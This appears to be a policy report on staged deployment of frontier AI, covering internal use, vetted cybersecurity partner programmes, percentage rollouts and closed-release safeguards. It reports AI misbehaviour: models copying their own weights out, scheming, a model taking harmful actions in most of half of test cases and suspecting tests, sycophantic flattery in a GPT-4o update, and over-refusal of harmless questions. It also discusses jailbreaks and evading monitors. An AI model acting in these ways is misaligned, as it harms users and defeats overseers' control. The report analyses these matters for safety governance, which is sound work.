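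The model itself might also copy its weights out of the company, as both Google and Meta mention. Google acknowledges that RAND's security levels are an imperfect guide to this risk, because RAND did not design them for it. An agent may already have legitimate access to systems that an outside attacker would spend months trying to enter.

### Apollo Research's proposal

Before the incidents of 2026, the most detailed case for rules on internal use came from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The paper argued that AI companies will first use their most advanced systems internally. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company gains most by automating their work. The improved models then help it automate more, and its lead grows. It might then offer less to the public, both to keep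 its methods secret and to use its best models itself.

The report focuses on two dangers. The first is that a company unknowingly delegates its research to a "scheming" model, which covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model could gain resources and influence over its successors while appearing to do its job. The second is that rapid progress inside one company gives it enough unobserved power to disrupt democratic institutions.

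Stix and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Companies should extend their safety frameworks to internal use and test models for scheming before staff use them.
- They should write rules on who may use an internal model and for what, with levels of access based on need and possibly on security clearance.
- A technical team should monitor internal use, and a separate board should oversee decisions about it.
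- Cleared staff and government agencies should receive a document on each model's capabilities, tests and safeguards before internal deployment.
- Companies and governments should prepare joint emergency plans for threats that get past everything else.

The paper compares this combination to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. Suppose, for illustration, that a sandbox fails to stop 10 per cent of harmful attempts and a monitor misses 20 per cent. If their failures are independent, 2 per cent of attempts get past both. But a model skilled enough to get past the sandbox is probably also better at fooling the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the attempts that reach it, 5 per cent get past both. A company should therefore test its safeguards together as well as separately.

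Developers of new pesticides and chemicals, and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, face requirements such as risk evaluations and limits on internal access before any product is sold. Software is easier to copy than a pathogen and changes faster, so regulators can't apply the same rules to AI unchanged. But these precedents answer the objection that it would be strange to regulate a product nobody has sold yet.

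When the report came out, it stated that governance of internal deployment "appears absent", while acknowledging how little companies had disclosed. That is no longer accurate, since OpenAI has introduced safety reviews and wide monitoring, and California requires summaries of internal risks. The prediction about holding models back seems more accurate after Mills's reporting. The danger to democracy remains much more speculative, because it would require one company to gain a large lead and then escape notice, but the case for testing and monitoring doesn't depend on that danger.

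### The case against heavy internal gates

Strict rules on internal use have drawbacks, including slower safety research. People who study deception or build monitors need to work with the strongest models, often without safeguards. If they have to wait for a long approval process, they will find problems later. OpenAI found the failures of its long-running model only because staff were using it. The model might have passed an approval process based on the company's existing tests, since those tests had missed the problem.

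Monitoring also uses computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says OpenAI needs 20 per cent more computing during development and that waits for new models will probably be longer. If every project needs 20 per cent more computing, a company with a fixed number of machines can do about a sixth less work. Alerts also interrupt people. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its new safeguards conservative and has been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary pauses.

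Meta observes that the strictest limits on access to a critical model's weights would be incompatible with active development, because too few people could work on the model. Delay also harms people outside the company if it holds up useful research in medicine or mathematics, and it may let a careless company overtake a careful one.

These are good arguments against a long approval process for every internal experiment, but they are weaker against requiring a small, monitored start. OpenAI's staff learned about the failures during such a start, and the company could pause because few people depended on the model. Internal use also puts outsiders at risk. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents and still suffered the attack. It seems reasonable to let a small group begin after a quick check, and to require stronger evidence before thousands of employees get the model or it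 can act on outside systems.

### What developers require and what outsiders can check

OpenAI now has the clearest general requirement of the four developers below. The safety case in Google's row is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Developer | Before staff use a model | During use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (November 2026) | A safety review before the model moves from research to internal deployment | Monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools |
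| Google (April 2026) | For high-risk internal uses of models with certain skills in stealth or AI research, a review of the remaining risk, with a safety case at critical levels | Periodic risk assessments for models that might undermine human control |
| Meta (version 2, April 2026) | Validated safeguards before further development at the critical threshold; unclear at the high threshold | Regular assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
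| Anthropic | Under its 2025 policy, since replaced, safeguards for employees as well as customers | Regular Risk Reports on all its models since February 2026 |

Outsiders can confirm that a company has made these promises but can rarely check whether it keeps them. Customers can notice when a public model changes or disappears, but nobody outside the company can see whether a safety review took place before engineers received a new model, or how many alerts they dismissed. Meta will draw on its monitoring of staff use for its internal-use risk report, but the report is meant only for the authorities.

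In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. For outsiders to judge these safeguards, companies would have to disclose figures they now mostly keep private, such as the number of serious incidents, the share their monitors caught and how long they took to respond. An independent auditor could check those figures against the logs without publishing the logs. The public now mostly learns of failures when a company reports them, an employee talks to a journalist, or a model leaves traces on another website, as OpenAI's did on GitHub.

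## Limited and controlled deployment: vetted partners and trial groups

After its own staff have used a model, a company can release it to some outsiders before releasing it to everyone. Developers mostly use limited deployment, which gives access to vetted partners, for abilities they don't want everyone to have. They use controlled deployment, which gives access to a small share of ordinary users, to find out how well a new version works for the public.

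### Project Glasswing

The best-documented limited deployments of 2026 are in cybersecurity. On 7 April, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of technology and security companies a preview of Claude Mythos, its most advanced model, but did not release it to the public. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. But a model that finds vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers can use, also lets the software's owners repair them first.

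The eleven launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* include Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for participants and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Participants use the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud company's, so they don't receive the weights.

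On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic writes in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most partners. New partners had to meet security requirements before they got access. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

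Anthropic therefore considers both whether it can trust a partner and how much damage an attack on that partner would do. The second criterion favours organisations whose software many others use. A small hospital may be easier to attack, but it benefits only indirectly, when its suppliers fix their products.

### How Anthropic checks applicants

Security professionals can also apply for access through a separate scheme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The scheme began with a single level of access to less capable models. Since October it has covered Mythos models and had three levels, which Anthropic calls tiers. All three would count as limited deployment in Meta's list, at least while Anthropic can account for each user.

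The levels differ mainly in how much attacking they allow. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
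| Red Team Access | Penetration tests and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applicant needs a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for proof of competence from a source it can check, such as an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A small testing firm without such proof can offer several weaker pieces of evidence, including a business registration at least a year old and two testers with recognised certificates. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

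Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access together with the US government, but members of Project Glasswing move into this level without new approval for current models. According to the October version of its programme page, Anthropic decides whether to refuse an organisation partly by considering whether someone could compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or the police, because they are more likely to pass the abilities on or use them for other purposes.

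Anyone who steals a partner's login gains the same access as the partner, so Anthropic also sets conditions for the partner's own security. For the two higher levels, these include background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and a login method that resists phishing. But Anthropic asks organisations to attest that these controls are in place, which is weaker than an inspection because a careless firm could attest to the controls without checking them.

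### Logs and clients

Because vetting can fail, the developer also needs to detect misuse by users it has approved. Anthropic stores all traffic on Mythos models for 30 days by default, and its staff can review conversations that its software flags. Most customers of Amazon's Bedrock service can't join the verification scheme yet because Bedrock doesn't support that human review.

As an exception, organisations that already had permission to use Anthropic's strongest models without data retention can keep that arrangement within the scheme for work on their own systems. This is understandable for a bank with confidential code, but it leaves Anthropic with less evidence if someone at the bank misuses the model. Anthropic is developing a system that would run automated checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure, which could solve most of this problem.

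Approval covers only work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs a second approval for each service. Usually, the firm's staff run the model and the client receives only the finished work, such as a report. Anthropic can remove a firm that serves clients without permission. It can also narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. An organisation that exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

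Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains the reasoning behind these rules. The company considers direct access the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. If a tool runs the model in the background and returns only a list of suggested repairs, its users cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic therefore opened applications for such tools before opening them for products in which customers write their own prompts. A suggested repair still shows where the flaw is, so this method works best when customers can scan only code they own.

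### Why vetted users get fewer refusals

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders found frontier models often refused their requests. These requests are hard to screen because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A hospital's security engineer might ask for an exploit to check whether a repair works, and an extortionist might send the same request. A filter based only on the request can't tell them apart, but a developer that has checked the engineer's identity and employer has better evidence of what the exploit is for.

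Suppose that 5 per cent of requests for exploits from the general public are malicious, but only 0.1 per cent of those from vetted users. A developer that refuses all such requests turns away 19 honest requests from the public for each malicious one, and 999 from vetted users. Refusal might still be worthwhile if the one malicious request could cause a disaster, so the developer has to consider the possible harm as well as the proportions.

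Vetted users still face some limits. Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, extortion and election interference at every level of its programme, and it warns that its filters will sometimes block permitted work. Its biology safeguards still apply to users approved for security work, because a penetration tester has no obvious need for help with biological viruses.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

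In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to the partners in Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos 5, which has the cyber safeguards lifted. In Meta's terms, Fable 5 was a closed release and Mythos 5 a limited deployment.

Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for requests that appear meant to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier detects such a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic found that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. In the rest, Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos.

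Anthropic can lift the safeguards for one subject at a time. It planned a similar programme for biologists, who would get the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. For later models, it has kept using separate names for the version with the public safeguards (Fable) and the version without them (Mythos). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent on a test of scientific research tasks, so the public safeguards made little difference on that test.

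When two tiers share one model, the developer has to measure the model's underlying abilities only once and can move an approved customer from one version to the other without further training. But vetting for Mythos now protects the public only as long as Fable's classifiers work, because anyone who gets past them has roughly what the vetted partners have. Before June, a member of the public who jailbroke Anthropic's best publicly available model got only the abilities of a model weaker than the one partners had.

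On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release. By 9 June it had released Fable 5 with safeguards that it called robust enough, which left outsiders little time to judge whether the classifiers were ready. The work may have been nearly finished on 2 June, but the quick change shows how much the boundary between the two tiers depends on the developer's own judgement.

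### Programmes at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. TestingCatalog, a website that follows AI products, reported that by April individual defenders could apply through ChatGPT and companies through OpenAI's sales staff. OpenAI initially limited the most permissive version to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The participants it named included US Bank and the security company Zscaler. OpenAI also gave its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to the American and British governments' AI testing institutes so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

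In June, OpenAI added a programme that allows vetted security companies to use its models on behalf of their customers. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 per cent on a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8 per cent for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The difference is small, so defenders probably value the special version mainly because it refuses fewer requests.

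OpenAI then divided its defenders into two groups, as announced in its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that members of Daybreak Blue use safeguarded general-purpose models for authorised defensive work such as code review and malware analysis. Daybreak Red is for more advanced work, including attacks. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that its members get GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can find previously unknown vulnerabilities and combine several exploits into one attack.

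OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber specially for security work, whereas Anthropic changes the safeguards around one model. A specially trained version needs its own capability tests, because the training may have added skill as well as removing refusals. But an ordinary user who bypasses the public model's safeguards doesn't gain any skill the extra training added.

OpenAI set similar limits on GPT-6 Astra. In August it delayed the model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. In September it began a wider release of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and planned to give the full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

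Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at first when it announced the model on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). A restricted release is a limited deployment in Meta's sense only if the developer vets the first users. A company may also admit users slowly because it lacks computing capacity.

### What Glasswing's partners found

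Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, reports the first results. About 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

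Anthropic gives more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. The table covers high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities up to 22 May.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real vulnerabilities among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
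| Repaired | 75 |

The rows aren't strict subsets, because some maintainers asked for unchecked reports. Still, they show that nine in ten of the checked findings were real and that the model often overestimated their severity. Six independent security firms did most of the checking, which makes these figures more reliable than the partners' total of 10,000. If review reduced the partners' total at the same rate, about 6,000 findings would remain, although partners may already have done some checking.

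Only 14 per cent of the serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic reported had been fixed. Across all levels of severity, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counts 97 fixes among 1,596 reported findings, or about 6 per cent. Anthropic points out that maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before a vulnerability becomes public, and that it may have missed some fixes. It also admits that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked it to slow down.

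The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust claims it wouldn't document. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but outsiders still can't check most of its results. The independent evidence is better for the model's skill at writing exploits. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in that skill. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate abilities, so Epoch's conclusion doesn't refute everything Schneier wrote.

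### The case for a head start

Anthropic's main argument for Glasswing is that defenders had limited time. In June it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. If owners of important software could find and fix the worst flaws in it before then, attackers would have fewer to exploit. A public release would have given attackers and defenders the model at the same time, and keeping it internal would have left the flaws in place.

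This argument depends on how quickly people can fix vulnerabilities. A head start helps a company that owns its code and can immediately assign engineers to fix it. Anthropic's business customers fixed over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a weaker, publicly available Claude model, partly because they were working on their own code. A head start is less useful to volunteers who receive more reports than they have time to handle. Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source projects with fixes and related security work.

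A long list of unrepaired flaws is also dangerous. On 22 May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious vulnerabilities that it hadn't yet reported to the maintainers. Anyone who stole that list could attack the software without access to Mythos. Developers and their partners therefore need to protect the model's findings as well as the model itself, and they may do better to search fewer projects and finish the repairs.

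### Objections to private selection

When a company limits a defensive tool to selected partners, others who need it have to wait. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. After the June expansion, Glasswing included about 200 organisations, so for each one with access, there were probably a thousand or more without it. Anthropic had a reasonable case for starting with widely used software, but its choice still gave some businesses an advantage over others. The launch partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which could improve their products while competitors waited.

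Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that national AI safety institutes should set the rules for access, with tiers based on a system's capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. If these criteria point to different tiers, the system goes into the most restricted of them. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, with identity checks, logs and a way to withdraw access. Anthropic already does most of this, so the main change would be to have a public body, answerable to voters or at least to a government, set the conditions.

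Public control could fix the conflict of interest, but it has drawbacks. An institute would need enough staff to keep up with applicants, and a defender under attack can't wait months for a decision. Governments also have different interests from defenders abroad. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It got permission to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June, and the government had lifted the restrictions by 30 June.

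Anthropic currently decides most applications itself, and the US government takes part in reviewing those for the most dangerous level. Letting rejected organisations appeal to an independent body would improve this process, because they can now only keep using the public models and reapply after seven days. Publishing regular figures on approvals and refusals, by country and type of organisation, would also help outsiders judge whether the selection is fair, without revealing anything useful to attackers.

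### Misuse through a partner

Even a carefully vetted partner's access to a model can be misused. An employee might use it to break into a former employer's systems, or an outsider might steal the employee's account. An honest partner might sell a service to a dishonest client. Anthropic's user limits, device rules and separate approvals for client work each address one of these problems.

The developer can close a partner's account but can't recall an exploit the partner has already received, so it must notice misuse quickly. This is easier with a team of 25 named people than with the public. For example, the developer can ask a tester why a model spent the night examining a system no client had asked about. For Defense Access, which has no default limit on users, Anthropic depends more on automated monitoring and the filters it has left in place.

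Special access also makes partners more attractive targets. A criminal who can't get past the public model's safeguards may find it easier to trick one of 200 organisations into giving up a password. This risk doesn't outweigh the benefits of limited deployment, but it is a good reason to give each person the lowest level of access their work requires. Anthropic advises organisations to do this, and to give the highest level only to people whose work is still blocked at the level below.

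### How a percentage rollout works

A controlled deployment lets a developer learn from ordinary users what it can't learn from vetted partners. Security engineers can tell the developer whether a model finds vulnerabilities, but their testing won't show how it responds to a lonely teenager or a pensioner who misunderstands his tax form.

In a typical percentage rollout, software assigns each account a number from 0 to 99, effectively at random. If accounts with the number 0 get the new model, about 1 per cent of users are in the trial. The assignment stays the same, so people don't switch between models mid-project. The developer can then add more numbers to raise the share to 10, 50 and finally 100 per cent.

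A comparison group of the same size keeps the old model, because users' behaviour also changes for reasons other than the model. If complaints rise during a week of school exams, they should rise in both groups, so only a difference between the groups is evidence about the new model. Suppose each group has 12 million users, and 1,200 people in the comparison group and 1,320 in the trial group complain that an answer upset them. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in fifty, so the new model is probably worse.

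The developer should decide in advance what would stop the trial. One confirmed case of serious help with a weapon should be enough. For common complaints, the rule might be a statistically clear increase over the comparison group. Without a written rule, people who want to launch the model can explain away each bad result. The passage on controlled deployments in Meta's framework covers the assessment before a trial and the report afterwards, but gives no rule for stopping one.

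Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If a developer checks ten times as results accumulate, a test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on a single check has about a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one. The developer can correct for this with a stricter cut-off, but it may prefer to accept some false alarms, since pausing a trial usually does less damage than continuing a harmful one.

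To stop a trial quickly, the developer has to keep the old model running and practise switching back to it, which is called a rollback. A rollback protects users from further answers by the new model, but it can't undo what the model has already done. If an agent has sent an email or deleted a folder, the developer can at best help repair the damage. Models that act on users' behalf therefore need smaller trials, or need to be limited to actions that users can reverse.

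Some gradual launches are not controlled deployments. Anthropic made Fable 5 fully available to API customers on the first day but added it to subscription plans in stages because it expected heavy demand. Such a schedule spreads the computing load, but it has no comparison group and does not limit the share of users with access.

### The GPT-4o update

A trial can succeed by its own measures and still mislead the developer. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

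The update combined several changes that had each looked promising. One of them rewarded the model during training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. It trusted the favourable numbers and released the update.

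OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the model's behavior was clearly a problem, and that night the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. It began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. The model had been available to everyone for about three days before the rollback began.

A larger trial probably wouldn't have helped, because people often enjoy flattery, and a trial that measures whether they like the answers can reward the fault it ought to detect. More users would have made OpenAI even more confident in the wrong conclusion. A better trial would have included a measure that flattery doesn't improve, such as whether the model corrects a user who is plainly wrong. OpenAI could also have read a sample of conversations with users' permission, or asked people a week later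 whether the advice had been any good.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. Volunteers are more likely to write detailed comments than people who don't know they are in a trial, but they are less typical of the public, so an optional trial can't replace one with randomly chosen users.

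### What a trial without incidents can prove

Even with the right measure, a small trial can miss rare harms. Suppose a service with 1.2 billion weekly users runs a week-long trial with 1 per cent of them, or 12 million people, and none of them suffers a serious incident. Serious incidents could still occur when the other users get access.

Let *p* be the chance that any one user has such an incident in a week, and *n* the number of users in the trial. If users are independent, the chance of seeing no incident is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest value of *p* that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

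(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A trial with 12 million users can't rule out a weekly rate of 3 serious incidents per 12 million users, or one in 4 million. If everyone then gets the model, that rate would mean 300 serious incidents a week among 1.2 billion users, though the true number may be zero.

This limit equals 3 divided by the share of users in the trial. It does not depend on the size of the service because, for a given share, a larger service has both more people in the trial and more people who could be harmed later.

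| Share of users in the trial | People in the trial | Weekly incidents that remain possible at full scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2 million | 3,000 |
| 1% | 12 million | 300 |
| 10% | 120 million | 30 |

A longer trial lowers the limit too. Four weeks without an incident at 1 per cent would reduce it to about 75 a week if the weekly risk stayed constant. It may not, since some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, take time to develop.

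The calculation also assumes that the developer detects every incident. If its monitors and users' reports catch only one in ten, the limit for a one-week trial at 1 per cent rises from 300 to 3,000. Many serious incidents happen offline. A person who follows bad medical advice may never tell the developer, and someone who gets help with a crime won't.

Users can share ways round the safeguards, and a method that few people can use during a trial can spread to thousands in an afternoon after a full launch. Attackers may also wait for the launch so that the developer doesn't discover their methods early. Those who don't want to wait can open many accounts. If a trial admits 1 per cent of accounts at random, someone with 100 accounts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one in, so a random trial doesn't keep a dangerous model away from determined people.

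A larger trial gives stronger evidence but exposes more people to any fault. If the true rate were one incident per 4 million users per week, a trial of 12 million people would cause about 3 incidents a week and a trial of 120 million about 30. This may be an acceptable way to learn about annoying or mildly harmful behaviour. When even one incident would be catastrophic, the developer has to get its evidence before the trial starts, as Meta does with its preliminary assessment.

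## Closed release: wide access without the weights

In a closed release, anyone who signs up can use the model, so the developer can't rely on knowing its users or keeping their number small. But every request passes through servers the developer controls, so the developer can check requests before they reach the model, check answers before they reach the user, and tighten either check quickly.

### From request to answer

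Some safeguards are built into the model before it reaches the server. According to El Economista's *¿Qué es Muse Spark?* (2026), Meta credits Muse Spark's refusals on chemical and biological weapons to filtered training data, later safety training, and safeguards in the surrounding system. Only those system safeguards depend on Meta's servers.

Filtering removes dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons, before the model can learn from it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) warns that filtering has limits. Much of this knowledge is also useful in medicine and computer security, and a model may use harmless material to work out what was removed. A user can also paste the missing text into the conversation.

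Developers therefore also train models to refuse dangerous requests. They show the model examples of such requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it turns down similar ones. This stops people who ask openly but works less well against jailbreaks, such as presenting the request as a scene in a novel.

The developer can also run a classifier on the server that scores each request, and block requests that score above a cut-off. A second classifier can check the model's answer, which helps when a disguised request gets past the first but produces plainly dangerous instructions. The developer has to run these systems on everyone's messages, including the great majority that are harmless.

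Other safeguards apply to the account. A person might ask about a chemical's properties on Monday, its suppliers on Tuesday and shipping rules on Friday. Each question is harmless on its own, so the developer has to look at them together to notice a plan.

| Layer | What it mainly stops | What it costs legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Open requests for dangerous help | Refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous |
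| Input classifier | Known jailbreaks and obvious misuse | Blocked questions and a short delay |
| Output classifier | Dangerous answers to disguised requests | Answers that break off or arrive later |
| Account checks | Banned users who return, and people with many accounts | Less privacy; exclusion of people without the right documents |
| Rate limits | Automated searches for jailbreaks and mass copying of answers | Interruptions for heavy users |
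| Monitoring | Misuse spread over many conversations | Less privacy, especially if staff read flagged messages |
| Bans | Further misuse from the same account | Lost access after a mistaken ban |
| Later fixes | Jailbreaks that people discover after launch | Changes in behaviour without warning |

The layers depend on one another. Suppose a program needs 10,000 attempts to find a wording that gets past the safeguards. With a limit of 100 messages a day, one account would need 100 days, but 100 accounts could finish in a day. How well a rate limit works therefore depends on the checks that stop people from opening more accounts.

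In Meta's tests of Muse Spark, adding product instructions and system safeguards blocked many more harmless cybersecurity questions but few additional attacks. Meta reports that the model alone wrongly refused 11.0 per cent of the harmless questions. In the Meta AI assistant, which includes the added layers, the share rose to 17.6 per cent in "Thinking" mode and 30.3 per cent in the default "Instant" mode. The success rate of attacks designed to get help with cyber misuse fell only from 9.0 to 8.2 per cent. The added layers may do better in practice, because the tests don't account for attackers whom Meta later detects and bans.

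A developer can block more dangerous questions without blocking more harmless ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that when Google added refusals to its API for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model's refusals of dangerous biology questions rose by almost 30 per cent within three months, while it answered harmless ones as readily as before. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer dangerous questions. A developer can strengthen or weaken a closed model's safeguards without telling anyone, so a test result may soon be out of date. Meta acknowledges that its results for Meta AI apply only to the system around the time of launch.

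### Muse Spark's ratings

In its April safety report on Muse Spark, Meta argues for a closed release. It tested three main versions: the "helpful-only" model, the ordinary model, and Meta AI with all its safeguards. The helpful-only version gives the best estimate of the model's knowledge, and Meta AI gives the best estimate of what a user can get from it.

| Domain | Rating before safeguards | Residual risk | Main reason |
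|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High | Moderate or lower | Strong performance on dangerous tasks, followed by high refusal rates |
| Cyberattacks | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | No success at complete attacks on networks |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Too little skill at long independent work or at evading monitors |

The cyberattack rating rests on Meta's conclusion that Muse Spark could carry out separate steps but couldn't combine them into an operation. The model solved 65.4 per cent of the hacking puzzles in Cybench, a public test, on a single attempt, and would probably exceed Meta's 75 per cent cut-off with ten attempts. But it completed none of ten realistic attacks that required moving through several machines.

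The loss-of-control rating also depends on skills the model lacks, because its behaviour was less reassuring. In Agentic Misalignment, a test that tempts models to take harmful actions, Muse Spark took them in 47.7 per cent of cases, which would have narrowly met Meta's example limit of 50 per cent. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took them. Meta argues that Muse Spark is bad at pursuing a hidden aim while doing another task, which would make such behaviour easier to catch.

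Meta can't be sure that the model behaved naturally in these tests. Muse Spark's output expressed suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8 per cent of samples from public benchmarks, but in only 2.0 per cent of those from Meta's internal tests. Meta found little sign that this changed the results, but acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole assessment look credible, and that behavioural tests can't rule this out.

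### Why Meta rated the weapons risk high

Meta started with tests of scientific knowledge. On a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that could be misused, the helpful-only model scored 88.4 per cent, against about 60 per cent for experts who answered a subset of the questions. Muse Spark also did much better than experts on practical virology problems. But vaccine researchers need the same knowledge, so Meta couldn't judge from these scores alone how much the model would help an attacker.

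Meta therefore worked with Faculty, a British AI company, on 44 tasks about "bottlenecks", the steps where a real attacker would probably get stuck. Specialists wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points on average, and "likely enabling" if it earned at least 70 per cent. The table counts tasks that reached either level.

| Type of task | Muse Spark, helpful-only | Best open-weight model tested |
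|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Carrying out an attack, including planning and secrecy | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

These scores could be too low or too high. The model had no internet access or other tools, so Meta treats the results as a lower bound. But Meta left "critical failures" out of the scores because experts disagreed about how to define them. An answer could therefore earn most of the points and still contain a mistake that would ruin the attempt. Another group of specialists reviewed some of the tasks and answers and agreed that, without safeguards, the model could make an attack easier.

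Meta chose the high rating because it could not rule out that the model could contribute substantially to an attack. That was sensible, because adding unnecessary safeguards is a less serious mistake than rating a dangerous model "moderate", which could leave it without them.

The results for the open-weight model, which Meta doesn't name, weaken the case for safeguards. If an attacker can download something about as useful, blocking Muse Spark adds less protection than its high rating suggests. SecureBio makes a similar point about closed models in general. Safeguards are still worthwhile because many would-be attackers have little technical skill, and Meta AI is much easier to use than a large model they would have to install.

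### The refusal tests and their limits

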